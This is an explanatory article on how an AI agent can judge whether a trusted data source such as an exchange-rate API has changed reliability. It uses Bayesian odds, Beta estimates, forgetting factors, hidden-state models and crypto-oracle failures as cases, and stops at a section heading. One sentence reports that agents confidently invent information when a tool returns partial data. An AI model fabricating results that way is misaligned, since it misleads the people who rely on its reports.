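# When a Trusted Data Source Changes: How an AI Agent Should Weigh, Monitor and Check an API

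## What does it mean for a trusted source to change regime?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on what they return. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and, in an agent, also produces requests to other programs. A tool is anything the agent can call with such a request, such as a search engine, a company database or another agent. Many tools sit behind an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests data or actions from another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) notes that agents now search literature databases, look up genes and book travel through APIs. An agent's answer can be no better than the tool results it is based on.

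A source is anything outside the agent that supplies it with data. Its reliability is the probability that a report from it is correct, for a given kind of query at a given time. A regime is a period in which the relationship between the source's reports and the truth stays the same, and a regime change is a lasting shift from one regime to another. This idea is closely related to what statisticians who study data streams call concept drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) models a stream as a series of stable periods with stretches of change between them.

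For example, a company might use a purchasing agent to pay foreign suppliers. For each invoice, the agent gets the exchange rate for the invoice date from an API, converts the amount into dollars and releases the payment. A rate counts as correct if it is within half a percent of the market rate for that date. For two years, the API is correct on 99% of calls. Then something changes at the provider without notice, and from then on the API is correct on 60%. At 1,000 invoices a month, wrong conversions rise from about 10 to about 400.

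The percentages are invented, but such errors do happen. On 15 March 2024, Google's currency display showed 4.98 ringgit to the dollar. Malaysia's central bank had quoted 4.7045 at 5 p.m. that day, according to *Google misquoted Malaysia ringgit's exchange rate*, a Reuters report in the Oman Observer. An agent that converted an invoice of 100,000 ringgit at Google's rate would have paid the supplier about $20,080 instead of the roughly $21,256 it owed.

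### What can change

Very different events could lie behind the fall from 99% to 60%.

| Kind of change | Example with the exchange-rate API |
|---|---|
| A fault | A software bug makes the API ignore the invoice date and return today's rate |
| Stale data | A cache (a store of recent answers) stops refreshing, and Friday's rates go out all the next week |
| A field with a new meaning or unit | The field "rate" switches from ringgit per dollar to dollars per ringgit |
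| A new operator or backend | The provider starts buying its rates from a cheaper supplier with poor data on small currencies |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone who profits from a wrong rate alters it |
| A change in the world | A government imposes currency controls, and nobody can buy dollars any longer at the official rate that the API reports |

Sending the request again, the usual engineering remedy, does not fix several of these. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) lists faults to inject when testing agents, and classes timeouts as faults that a retry can fix, unlike stale data and changed field structures. A unit can also change because of an event outside the API. According to the Wikipedia text on Google's page for the zloty, Poland replaced every 10,000 old zloty with one new zloty on 1 January 1995, so a program that confused the two would have been wrong by a factor of 10,000.

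The agent often cannot see where in the supply chain the change happened. Google said that its incorrect ringgit rate came from a third party (Free Malaysia Today, *Google Malaysia says sorry over erroneous USD-ringgit exchange rate*, 2024). It had already pointed to outside data providers in January 2024, after a similar error with the zloty (TVN24, *Google Poland issues statement regarding zloty exchange rates turmoil*, 2024). The fault may also lie in the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to the API. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool as the unit to evaluate.

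The cause of a change still matters because it determines which response will work. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes with different causes can look alike in the data and yet require different responses. In the purchasing example, a frozen cache and a new currency control both produce rates that suppliers dispute. Switching to another provider solves the problem of the frozen cache, but it doesn't help with the currency control if the other provider reports the same official rate. Manipulation differs from both because the manipulator can choose which reports to falsify and when.

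### One error or a new regime

A source that is correct 99% of the time is wrong about once in every hundred calls, so a single bad rate is consistent with the old regime. Webb and colleagues distinguish an outlier, which is one anomalous item in an otherwise unchanged stream, from a blip, which is a short run of items from a different distribution before the old one returns. How long a change must persist to count as lasting is partly a matter of choice. Their definitions don't set a minimum length for a stable period because the right value differs between domains. For the purchasing agent, a sensible measure would be the number of payments that go out in the meantime.

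The ringgit error shows how hard it can be to tell whether a source has changed regime. It was Google's second that year. Business Today's *BNM Claims Google Published Inaccurate MYR Exchange Rates* (2024) reported that in early February Google had shown 6.24 ringgit to the dollar on a day when the currency traded between 4.7480 and 4.7630. Two errors less than six weeks apart could be accidents, or they could mean that the feed had been less reliable all along than its users assumed. In that second case, the regime had not changed, and only the users' estimate of its reliability was wrong.

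People also make the opposite mistake and take a lasting fault for noise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the trouble at first looked like normal variation in performance.

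This confusion is most likely when the change is gradual. A provider may move 5% of its traffic to a new backend, then 20%, then all of it. If the old backend is correct 99% of the time and the new one 60%, overall reliability at the 5% stage is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%, which a user could easily dismiss as a bad week. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that early in such a transition, while the old and new sources of the data are both active, an item from the new one is easy to mistake for random noise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes another pattern, incremental drift, in which the old state becomes the new one through intermediate states with no clear boundary. For example, an API's rates might lag the market by a minute, later by an hour, and later by a day. An old regime can also return, as with an API that goes wrong every weekend while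 the markets are closed.

A change may affect all queries or only some. An overall accuracy of 60% could mean that every query has a 60% chance of a correct answer, or that the API is always right on the currencies behind 60% of the invoices and always wrong on the others. In the second case, an agent that knows only the average will distrust good euro rates and put far too much trust in bad ringgit rates. Webb and colleagues call a change confined to part of the cases subconcept drift. Their example is a new form of fraud, which alters the odds of fraud only for the transactions it touches.

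Average reliability can also fall while the source stays the same. Suppose the API is correct on 99.9% of euro queries and 90% of ringgit queries, and 9% of the invoices are in ringgit. Average reliability is then 99%. If the company shifts its buying to Malaysia and half the invoices come in ringgit, it drops to about 95%. That is why the definition of reliability refers to a given kind of query.

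### Loud and quiet failures

A loud failure is easy to detect because the API returns an error message, the request times out, or the reply is in a form that no program can read. A quiet failure is a well-formed, plausible answer that is wrong. It typically arrives with status code 200, the web's standard code for success.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial people-search API with four versions of a request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Written in the vendor's own vocabulary, the request returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned zero. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, it returned 160,884, exactly the same number as when the size condition was left out, so the server had evidently dropped the condition. All four replies carried code 200 and no error field. The large, plausible count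 is harder to catch than the zero, which might make a careful reader suspicious. Several of the paper's authors work for the firm whose gateway carried the calls.

This behaviour is common. Dip and colleagues sent 15 public research APIs plausible but faulty requests, such as ones with a slightly misnamed filter. Eleven failed without reporting an error on at least one kind of fault, and the worst count was 691 times too large.

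An API that ignores filter names it does not recognise makes regime changes harder to notice, although this behaviour is not itself a regime change if the API has always worked that way. Suppose an exchange-rate provider with such an API renames its date field. The agent's request, which was correct for two years, now returns today's rate for every invoice, with a success code. tianpan.co's *Stale Tool Descriptions Are Your Agent's Biggest Silent Failure* describes a similar case, in which a backend team replaces a numeric user ID with an identifier in another format, and the agent, still sending the number, gets the wrong customer's record or none.

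Some quiet failures are easier to detect than others. On 1 January 2024 some websites showed the euro at up to 5.73 zloty, 32% above its real value of about 4.34, as PAP's *Finance ministry queries Google about 'fake' zloty exchange rate* reported. In February 2025 Google showed the dollar at 8,170 rupiah, down from 16,335.25, according to IDNFinancials' *US dollar and euro on Google plummet by over 50%*. A rule that held back any rate more than 10% away from the previous day's would have stopped both errors, but not the 4.98 ringgit rate of March 2024, which was off by 6%.

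Obvious failures are less worrying than subtle ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that most agents handle genuine technical failures gracefully. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents tend to admit failure when a tool refuses a request outright, but tend to confidently invent information when it returns partial data.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

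How far should one wrong report move the agent towards thinking that the source has changed? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that something is so with the probability that it is not: a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

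Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the API's accuracy has dropped to 60%. It then checks one report against the central bank's published rate and finds the report wrong. A wrong report has probability 40% in the new regime and 1% in the old, so the likelihood ratio is 40. The odds go from 1:99 to 40:99, a probability of about 29%. A second error would raise the odds to 1,600:99, or about 94%. A correct report has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, so it takes seven or eight correct reports to cancel one error.

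This arithmetic assumes that the agent knows what the bad regime looks like and that errors within a regime are independent. If the old regime had occasional outages that produced several wrong rates in a row, the second error would be much weaker evidence of a change.

The evidence in the calculation came from a check, which uses extra resources to test a report against something other than the report itself. Without a check, the agent has seen only a plausible number. If wrong rates look just like right ones, a plausible number is equally probable in both regimes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change however many calls the agent makes.

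### Three decisions

The agent has to decide separately how much weight to give the current report, whether to conclude that the source has changed, and how much checking to do. At a 29% probability of change, the agent should rely less on the next rate, but dropping the provider would be rash. At the same probability, it might reasonably check a $200,000 invoice but not a $20 one. Even if the agent is certain that the source has changed, it need not discard the reports. A source whose rates fall within the narrow band of correct values 60% of the time still provides a good deal of information, because far more of the possible values are wrong.

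A long record of accurate reports is little help in judging whether the source has since changed. Suppose the company has checked 10,000 past reports and found 9,900 correct. That puts the reliability of the old regime between roughly 98.8% and 99.2%. But the next report deserves a weight somewhere between 60% and 99%, depending on how probable it is that the change has already happened. Checking another 10,000 old reports would make the 99% estimate more precise but barely change that probability.

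The reports from before last night were equally probable whether or not the source changed last night, so their likelihood ratio on that question is 1. The record does affect the prior odds, because a long run without a change suggests a low hazard rate, the probability per call that a regime change occurs. But a hazard rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 10,000 calls without a change about 5% of the time, so the record does not firmly rule it out. At 1,000 invoices a month, that rate means about a one-in-four chance of a change within the month. The hazard rate can also change, and may jump on the day the provider changes hands.

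The right amount of checking also depends on what a wrong payment costs and what a check costs, and neither figure is in the record. A good record also makes it tempting for the company to stop checking. If the agent has made 5,000 calls since the last check, it has only 5,000 well-formed replies from that time, and a quiet failure would have produced those too.

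## How much weight should a report get if the source may have changed?

The weight a report deserves is the probability that it is correct, given what the agent has learned about the source. The simplest way to estimate this is to count past successes and failures. The agent can also count recent reports more heavily than old ones, or model the regime change. After a few errors, these methods give very different estimates. To compare them, suppose for now that the purchasing agent finds out soon after each payment whether the exchange rate was right.

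### Counting successes and failures

If a source has given r correct reports and s wrong ones, the Beta estimate of its reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This estimate is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible reliability is given the source's record. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every reliability between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. A source with no record therefore gets 50%, and one with seven correct reports and one wrong gets 8/10, or 80%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used this estimate in *The Beta Reputation System* to rate traders in online markets. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) includes it among its models of how people learn to trust an automated adviser.

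The count works well while the source stays the same, but it reacts slowly to a change, and a longer record makes it slower. Suppose the company has checked 10,000 rates and found 9,900 correct, and the API's accuracy then drops to 60%. The Beta estimate needs about 3,000 more reports to fall to 90%. At 1,000 invoices a month, that takes three months and lets through about 1,200 wrong conversions. If the company had checked only 1,000 rates, with the same share correct, the estimate would fall to 90% after about 300 reports.

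### Discounting old reports

A forgetting factor, written λ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the old evidence each time new evidence arrives. Before adding a report, the agent multiplies both r and s by λ. It then adds 1 to r if the report was correct, or to s if it was wrong, and puts the results into the same Beta formula. With λ = 1 the agent forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it uses only the latest report.

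If the source may have changed, the order of the reports matters. Jøsang and Ismail consider 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. A plain count puts the chance that the next report is good at 50%. A forgetting factor of 0.9, which cuts the weight of every earlier report by 10% each time a new one arrives, puts it at 14%.

This faster reaction makes the estimate less certain. The total weight of the evidence can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 reports for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Even a perfect source therefore scores at most about 92% (11/12) with λ = 0.9 and 99% with λ = 0.99. When λ is very low, a single report can outweigh nearly everything before it. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give an example with λ = 0.5 in which five successes produce an estimate of about 75% and one failure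 then lowers it to roughly 50%.

One rule of thumb sets the discount factor λ to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of reports over which the source is expected to stay the same. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't include a method for estimating m. They also calculated the discounted estimate's error for a simulated source with four hidden states, whose success rates were 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. When the source was more likely to leave its current state than to stay in it, the best policy was to forget almost nothing, because recent reports were little help in predicting the next one. When the source stayed in its current state more than 90% of the time, forgetting could help, but the error depended heavily on the exact factor. They conclude that discounting makes sense only if changes are fairly rare.

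### Modelling the change itself

If changes to the API are abrupt, old reports are either fully relevant, because nothing has happened, or almost irrelevant, because the regime has changed. A hidden-state model tracks the probability of each case, whereas a forgetting factor treats every old report as slightly out of date. The state is the regime, and it is hidden because the agent sees only the reports and how they turned out.

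In the running example, the API is right 99% of the time in the good regime and 60% in the bad one. Let the hazard rate h be 0.001 per call, and assume that the API never returns to the good regime. If b is the probability that it is already in the bad regime, the agent first allows for a change before the next call:

b′ = b + (1 − b) × h

The next report then deserves a weight of

0.99 × (1 − b′) + 0.60 × b′

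Once the agent learns the outcome, it applies Bayes' rule. After a wrong report,

b = 0.40 b′ / (0.40 b′ + 0.01 (1 − b′))

and after a correct one,

b = 0.60 b′ / (0.60 b′ + 0.99 (1 − b′))

During a clean run, each call adds about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of the bad regime, and each correct report removes about 40% of that probability. The two effects balance when the probability just before a call is about 0.25%. Starting from even odds, about twenty correct reports bring the probability down to this level, and a longer clean run doesn't lower it further. The prior here follows from the hazard rate and the recent record, whereas the odds calculation in the previous section assumed a prior of 1%.

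If the API now gets a rate wrong, the error multiplies the odds of the bad regime by 40, raising its probability to about 9%. A second error in a row raises it to about 80%, and a third to about 99%. The table shows the weight each method gives to the next report after 1,000 correct ones and then some errors in a row. A run of 1,000 correct reports is unusually good for a 99% source, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

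| Errors in a row | Plain count | Forgetting factor 0.99 | Forgetting factor 0.9 | Hidden-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 75.8% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 69.1% | 60.2% |

After three errors, the plain count still gives 99.6%. With the factor of 0.9, the estimate falls further, but it falls most after the first error, which is usually an accident. The hidden-state model's estimate falls only a little after the first error and sharply after the second.

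The two-regime model assumes that the agent knows in advance how reliable each regime is. If it doesn't, it can estimate the new regime's reliability from the reports since the change. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes a model that does this when the time of the change is also unknown. The model makes a separate prediction for every possible starting point of the current regime, using only the results since then, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its starting point. The resulting estimate can be lower than the two-regime model's. For example, if an agent was sure the API had changed just before the three errors, and knew nothing about the new regime, it would count no successes and three failures, which gives a Beta estimate of 1/5, or 20%.

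### Why clustered errors are stronger evidence

Two errors in a row put the probability of the bad regime at 80%, but two errors 20 calls apart leave it near 9%, because the 19 correct reports in between undo the effect of the first error.

| Correct reports between two errors | Probability of the bad regime after the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 11% |
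| 19 | 9% |

If the API's accuracy had already dropped to 60% at the first error, the API must then have produced 19 correct reports in a row. A source with 60% accuracy does that about six times in 100,000, while one with 99% accuracy does it 83% of the time. A good source's errors will usually be far apart, so a change is a much better explanation for errors that come close together.

Like the earlier calculation with odds, this argument assumes independent errors. If ten invoices carry the same date and currency, one wrong rate produces ten wrong conversions, and the agent should count them as one error. Outages can also make errors cluster in the good regime. If an error there is followed by another 50% of the time, the second error's likelihood ratio is only 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the probability of the bad regime falls slightly, from 9% to about 8%. To interpret a cluster, an agent needs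 to know how often the source produced clusters when it was working normally.

### Where the hazard rate comes from

A hazard rate of 0.001 means one change per 1,000 calls on average, or about one a month for the purchasing agent, which is high for a commercial API. The agent's operator can get a better figure by applying the Beta estimate to the changes themselves. Two years without a change, at 1,000 calls a month, give an estimate of 1/24,002, or about 0.00004. A single change would roughly double it. Since one source rarely changes often enough to provide a good estimate, the operator can also pool the histories of similar APIs.

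The chance that a source has changed often depends on elapsed time rather than the number of calls. If an API changes once a year on average, the hazard rate per call is 1 in 12,000 for an agent that calls it 1,000 times a month, but 1 in 365 for one that calls it once a day. An agent that returns to a source after three months should allow for three months of possible changes before its first call. The operator can also raise the rate temporarily around a known event, such as the release of a new API version.

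The next table repeats the calculation for several hazard rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Hazard rate per call | After one error | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.4% | 14% | 87% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 29% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the hazard rate is set too high, the agent mistakes ordinary errors for regime changes. At 0.01, each isolated error puts the probability of the bad regime at about half, and a healthy API makes about ten errors a month. If the rate is too low, the agent trusts a broken source for longer. The added delay is short when accuracy falls from 99% to 60%, because about two more reports from the bad regime make up for a hazard rate that is ten times too low. If the API were still right 95% of the time in the bad regime, it would take more than 50 reports. The hazard rate therefore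 matters most for small changes in reliability, where each report carries little information. The probability at which the agent should raise an alarm is a separate choice, which depends on how much harm false alarms and delays would do.

### How people estimate it

People face the same problem with advisers, shops and weather forecasts, and psychologists have measured how they deal with it. Many of their models use the delta rule:

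new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate α determines how much the latest outcome counts. With a constant α, the rule is equivalent to a forgetting factor of 1 − α, apart from the starting values, and has the same weakness. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (2013) illustrates this with a fictional share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A constant learning rate gives good predictions before the jump and poor ones just after it.

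People do adjust their learning rate. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues asked 18 volunteers to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but the two colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers started with the volatile phase. In both groups, recent outcomes influenced choices more strongly during the volatile phase.

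The researchers compared the volunteers with a Bayesian model that estimated the volatility from the outcomes, much as an agent might estimate a hazard rate. In both phases, the model's learning rate was within one standard error of the volunteers' average. When blue's chance of being correct fell from 75% to 20% after the long stable phase, the model's estimates still left it unclear 15 trials later whether anything had changed. After another 25 trials, its uncertainty about the new odds was low again, but its volatility estimate remained high, so it would have reacted faster to the next change. By the same logic, an agent should assign a higher hazard rate to an API that has broken once. However, the model predicted only slightly more of the volunteers' choices (87%) than two models with fitted learning rates (85% and 86%), according to the supplement by Behrens and colleagues.

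People differ greatly in how much they adjust their predictions when a source may have changed. In an experiment first published in 2010 and reprinted in Nassar's dissertation, 30 people predicted the next number in a series whose average jumped about once every 25 trials. Their learning rate, the fraction of each error by which they adjusted their next prediction, rose after a surprisingly large error and stayed high for several trials after a jump. An error of the same size had more effect when the numbers were normally close together. But the average learning rate was 0.07 for one participant and 0.71 for another. Nassar and his co-authors could explain much of this variation by assuming that people expected jumps at different rates. Their model also matched the data more closely when it underweighted the evidence that a jump had occurred.

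*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (2016) gives the formula for the learning rate in this kind of model:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred, and τ reflects how uncertain the current estimate is. If a change is certain, α is 1 and the latest outcome replaces the old estimate. In a long stable period, Ω and τ are both small, so a new outcome changes the estimate little.

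The studies closest to the purchasing agent's problem concern human advisers. *Associative learning of social value* (Behrens, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) compared learning from a social partner with learning from rewards, and found similar computations in separate brain pathways. Later researchers built on this kind of task. In the version in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* (2026), the player bets on a lottery using a visual cue that shows the true odds and advice from someone who knows more but may have an incentive to mislead. The adviser is consistently helpful in some phases and changes intentions rapidly in another. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) reports that volatility made players follow the advice less often and bet fewer points. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), players with a consistently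 helpful adviser saw the adviser's intentions as stable and gave the advice more weight.

These experiments show that people can take volatility into account, but they are weaker evidence of how people do it. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (2026) points out that models of this behavior assume a fixed link between learning and uncertainty, volatility or inferred changes. Such a model could fit a person's choices fairly well even if that person follows a different rule.

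### When only one kind of query is affected

Suppose the API's ringgit rates become only 60% accurate while its other rates stay 99% accurate, and one invoice in ten is in ringgit. About nine correct rates in other currencies will typically separate two consecutive wrong ringgit rates. An agent that keeps one record for the whole API sees two scattered errors and puts the probability of the bad regime at about 13%. An agent that keeps a separate record for the ringgit sees two errors in a row and puts the probability at 80%, if the hazard rate is again 0.001 per ringgit call.

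If the agent keeps a separate record for each currency, it will never have a useful one for a currency that appears on three invoices a year. Separate records also don't account for causes of failure that currencies may share, such as a frozen cache. The agent can deal with this by considering two hypotheses, that the whole API has changed and that only its ringgit rates have. A wrong ringgit rate supports both equally. Ten correct euro rates then reduce the odds of the first, relative to no change, by a factor of about 150 and don't affect the odds of the second. If zloty rates start to fail as well, a change to the whole API becomes the better explanation.

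### How a source earns trust back

The worked example assumes that the API never recovers. Correct reports can still restore trust after a few errors, because they make it more likely that the change never happened, but they are a poor way to recognise a repair. With this assumption, if the agent had checked 100 reports since the change and found 40 wrong, it would need more than 200 correct reports in a row before it considered the good regime as likely as the bad one. At 1,000 invoices a month, that takes about a week.

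A better model also allows the source to recover. ElSalamouny and colleagues describe a source that alternates between long reliable spells and shorter ones in which it almost always fails. It leaves the reliable state 1% of the time. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (2015) gives the general rule for a source that can switch in either direction, which is to adjust the old belief for a possible switch before adding each new piece of evidence. If the purchasing agent is certain that the API is in the bad state but allows a 0.001 chance of repair per call, the probability that the API is in the good state rises to 50% after 12 correct reports in a row and to 95% after 18.

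Outside information can restore trust sooner. If the provider announces a fix and the agent gives the announcement a 50% chance of being true, six correct reports are enough to raise the weight to 95%. A forgetting factor also restores trust eventually, but much more slowly. With λ = 0.99, the weight takes about 230 correct reports to climb from 60% to 95%, compared with 17 in the hidden-state model that allows the source to recover. In all these cases, the agent must keep testing the API, because it will never learn of the recovery if it stops calling it.

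### If the agent doesn't learn which reports were wrong

The main limitation of all these calculations is that they assume the agent learns whether each report was right, and a purchasing agent often won't. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that feedback can be partial, delayed or corrupted, and each affects the result differently.

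When the agent gets no feedback, the probability that the source has changed rises with every call. With a hazard rate of 0.001, a source that has finished a long, fully checked clean run has about a 10% chance of being in the bad regime 100 unchecked calls later, and a 63% chance after 1,000. The weight of its next report falls from 99% to about 95% and then to 74%, even though the agent has seen no errors. The agent also needs less evidence to conclude that the source has changed. If it checks the 100th report after the clean run and finds it wrong, that single error raises the probability of the bad regime to 81%.

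An agent can misread feedback that reveals only some errors. Suppose half of all errors lead to underpayment, and suppliers complain when they are underpaid but not when they are overpaid. A complaint is still as strong evidence of a change as before. Its probability is 20% if the source has changed and 0.5% if it hasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40. But silence is weaker evidence against a change than a report known to be correct, with a ratio of 0.80 rather than 0.61. An agent that treats silence as confirmation will therefore regain trust in the source too quickly after each complaint. Delay adds to the problem, because the company makes another 1,000 payments in the month a supplier might take to object.

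The feedback can also be wrong, for instance if the central bank publishes an incorrect rate or the supplier looks up the wrong date. If the agent can't confirm any of the reports, it can judge them only by their content, and an unexpected exchange rate could mean either that the API has failed or that the market has moved.

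## When a report is surprising, has the world changed or has the source broken?

Suppose the exchange-rate API reports that a supplier's currency is worth $0.20, and on the next call reports $0.12, a fall of 40%. The dollar value of an invoice for 100,000 units of that currency drops from $20,000 to $12,000. If the currency has really fallen, paying $20,000 wastes $8,000, but if the API is faulty, paying $12,000 leaves the supplier $8,000 short. The agent can't yet use the hidden-state model from the previous section, because one of the model's inputs is whether the report was right.

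### One reading, two unknowns

A reading x is the true rate w multiplied by the source's error factor e, which equals 1 when the source is correct (x = w × e). The agent sees only x, so a reading at 60% of its old level is equally consistent with a true fall to 60% and no error, an unchanged rate and an error factor of 0.6, or a true fall to 80% and an error factor of 0.75.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different explanations predict exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. Calling the API again therefore won't help if the fault is lasting.

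The agent can compare how probable each explanation was beforehand. Suppose a true 40% fall between two calls has a probability of 0.0005, and a fault that produces such a reading has a probability of 0.002. A fault is then 0.002/(0.002 + 0.0005), or 80% likely. This figure depends entirely on the two assumed rates, which are hard to know because few companies have a long record of 40% falls. The true-fall rate also depends on the news. In a week when a government has stopped defending its currency, it might be 0.02, and the same reading from the same API would then be only about 9% likely to be a fault.

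### What a second source adds

The agent then consults a second source, which also shows the fall. Suppose the probability of seeing this is 0.99 if the fall is real, and 0.001 if the first API is at fault and the second source is independent of it. The odds of a fault were 4 to 1, and they become 4 × 0.001/0.99, or about 0.004 to 1. The probability of a fault therefore drops from 80% to about 0.4%.

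The calculation changes if the two sources can fail together. If both providers buy their rates from the same supplier, the same bad number might reach both APIs in 30% of the cases in which the first shows a false fall. The probability that the second API agrees when the first is wrong is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.001, or about 0.30. The odds of a fault are 4 × 0.30/0.99, or about 1.2 to 1, so a fault is still 55% likely.

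| Share of faults that also affect the second source | Probability of a fault after both show the fall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 100% | 80% |

Even a 1% overlap makes a fault ten times more likely than it would be with full independence. Adding more sources that draw on the same upstream feed doesn't fix this. If a third one also showed the fall, the probability would stay at 55%, because nearly all of what remains is the case where the shared feed is wrong.

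Disagreement between the sources is much more reliable evidence than agreement. If the second source still shows $0.20, a fault in the first is more than 99% likely, with or without the 30% overlap, because a shared fault would have made the two agree. The main weakness in this conclusion is that the second source may update late. If that would make it miss a real fall 20% of the time, the probability of a fault is closer to 95%.

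### Two price feeds that failed in opposite ways

Cryptocurrency platforms have faced this problem with large sums at stake. Their programs run on a blockchain and can't look up prices themselves, so they depend on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data.

In June 2019, Synthetix, a platform for trading tokens that track currencies and other assets, received a wrong price because a source had broken, not because the market had moved. Synthetix took its prices from several commercial APIs, and by its own account, one of them began intermittently reporting the Korean won at 1,000 times its actual price. The oracle, which combined the APIs' prices, had a rule for discarding outliers, but an earlier unnoticed outage had left only two APIs supplying the won, so it averaged them. The result was about 500 times the correct price.

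A trading bot detected the error and traded in and out of the won token, making over $1 billion in paper profit in less than an hour. In *Synthetix Lost 37 Million sETH in an Oracle Attack*, Shome (2019) put the loss at 37 million of the platform's ether-tracking tokens and noted that nobody could calculate their cash value. Users raised the alarm, Synthetix stopped the oracle, and the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades for a bounty.

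In this case it was easy to tell that the source had broken, because a currency doesn't become 1,000 times more valuable overnight, let alone jump back and forth between two prices that far apart. With only two sources there was no majority, but comparing both with the previous price would have shown which one to drop. The oracle dropped neither and produced a third price that no source had reported.

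In May 2022 the market really did move. LUNA, the coin of the Terra blockchain, fell from almost $120 to fractions of a cent in little over a month. Venus Protocol, a platform that lends against cryptocurrency deposits, valued LUNA with a price feed from Chainlink, a large oracle provider. According to Venus's incident report, the feed hit a price floor at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May and stopped at $0.107 while the market kept falling. Venus noticed four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused the platform at about 15:15.

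The feed stopped because of a safety rule. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* traces the failure to a minimum price of $0.10 written into the feed. The contract code in Ackee's guide to Chainlink's feeds rejects any new price outside a preset range, which leaves the last accepted price in place. Chainlink described the limit as protection against flash crashes and market manipulation, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). In effect, the feed's designers had decided in advance that a price below $0.10 would be an error.

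Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA on Venus. The tokens were worth about $24.6 million at the frozen price, but about $2.3 million at $0.01. The depositors borrowed other assets against the higher figure and had no reason to repay. Venus first reported that $13.5 million had been borrowed, and later reported a shortfall of about $14.2 million. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender using the same feed, lost more than $8.3 million according to The Record, though DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022* gives $6 million. According to crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* (2022), Blizz said it couldn't pause in time because of its timelock, a compulsory delay before changes take effect.

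A rule that rejected extreme prices would have protected Synthetix, but such a rule caused the losses at Venus and Blizz. A tighter limit blocks more false prices but also more real ones, and a looser limit does the reverse. Comparing the reported price with the price on any working exchange would have exposed both errors.

The same collapse also led many sources to make the same error. After the crash, Terra's developers launched a new coin, again called LUNA, and renamed the old one. Mirror Protocol, a lender on the old blockchain, relied on prices from that chain's validators, the many separate operators who run it. The Record's *Mirror Protocol suffers $2 million exploit after $90 million stolen in October* (2022) quotes an observer who found that validators were reporting the new coin's price, about $9.80, for the old coin, which was worth about $0.0001. CertiK's *Mirror Protocol Exploited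 Due to Incorrect Oracle Price* reports that some validators had not updated their software after the split, and describes a loan of about $300,000 against collateral worth $10. Polling the validators would have shown many of them agreeing on the wrong price for the same reason.

After its losses, Venus moved to a design that takes prices from several oracles and tests whether they are trustworthy before using them, according to an OpenZeppelin audit. Chainlink objects to mixing data from several oracles, arguing that weaker feeds dilute a good one. Chainlink has a commercial interest in this argument, but the won error supports the argument against averaging. The objection is weaker when the second source is used only to decide whether to believe the first. A single reputable provider can also make mistakes. After the won error, Synthetix named Chainlink as its partner for a more reliable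 oracle, but Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* later reported that a human error at Chainlink had produced a wrong silver price.

### Judging a source by what one already believes

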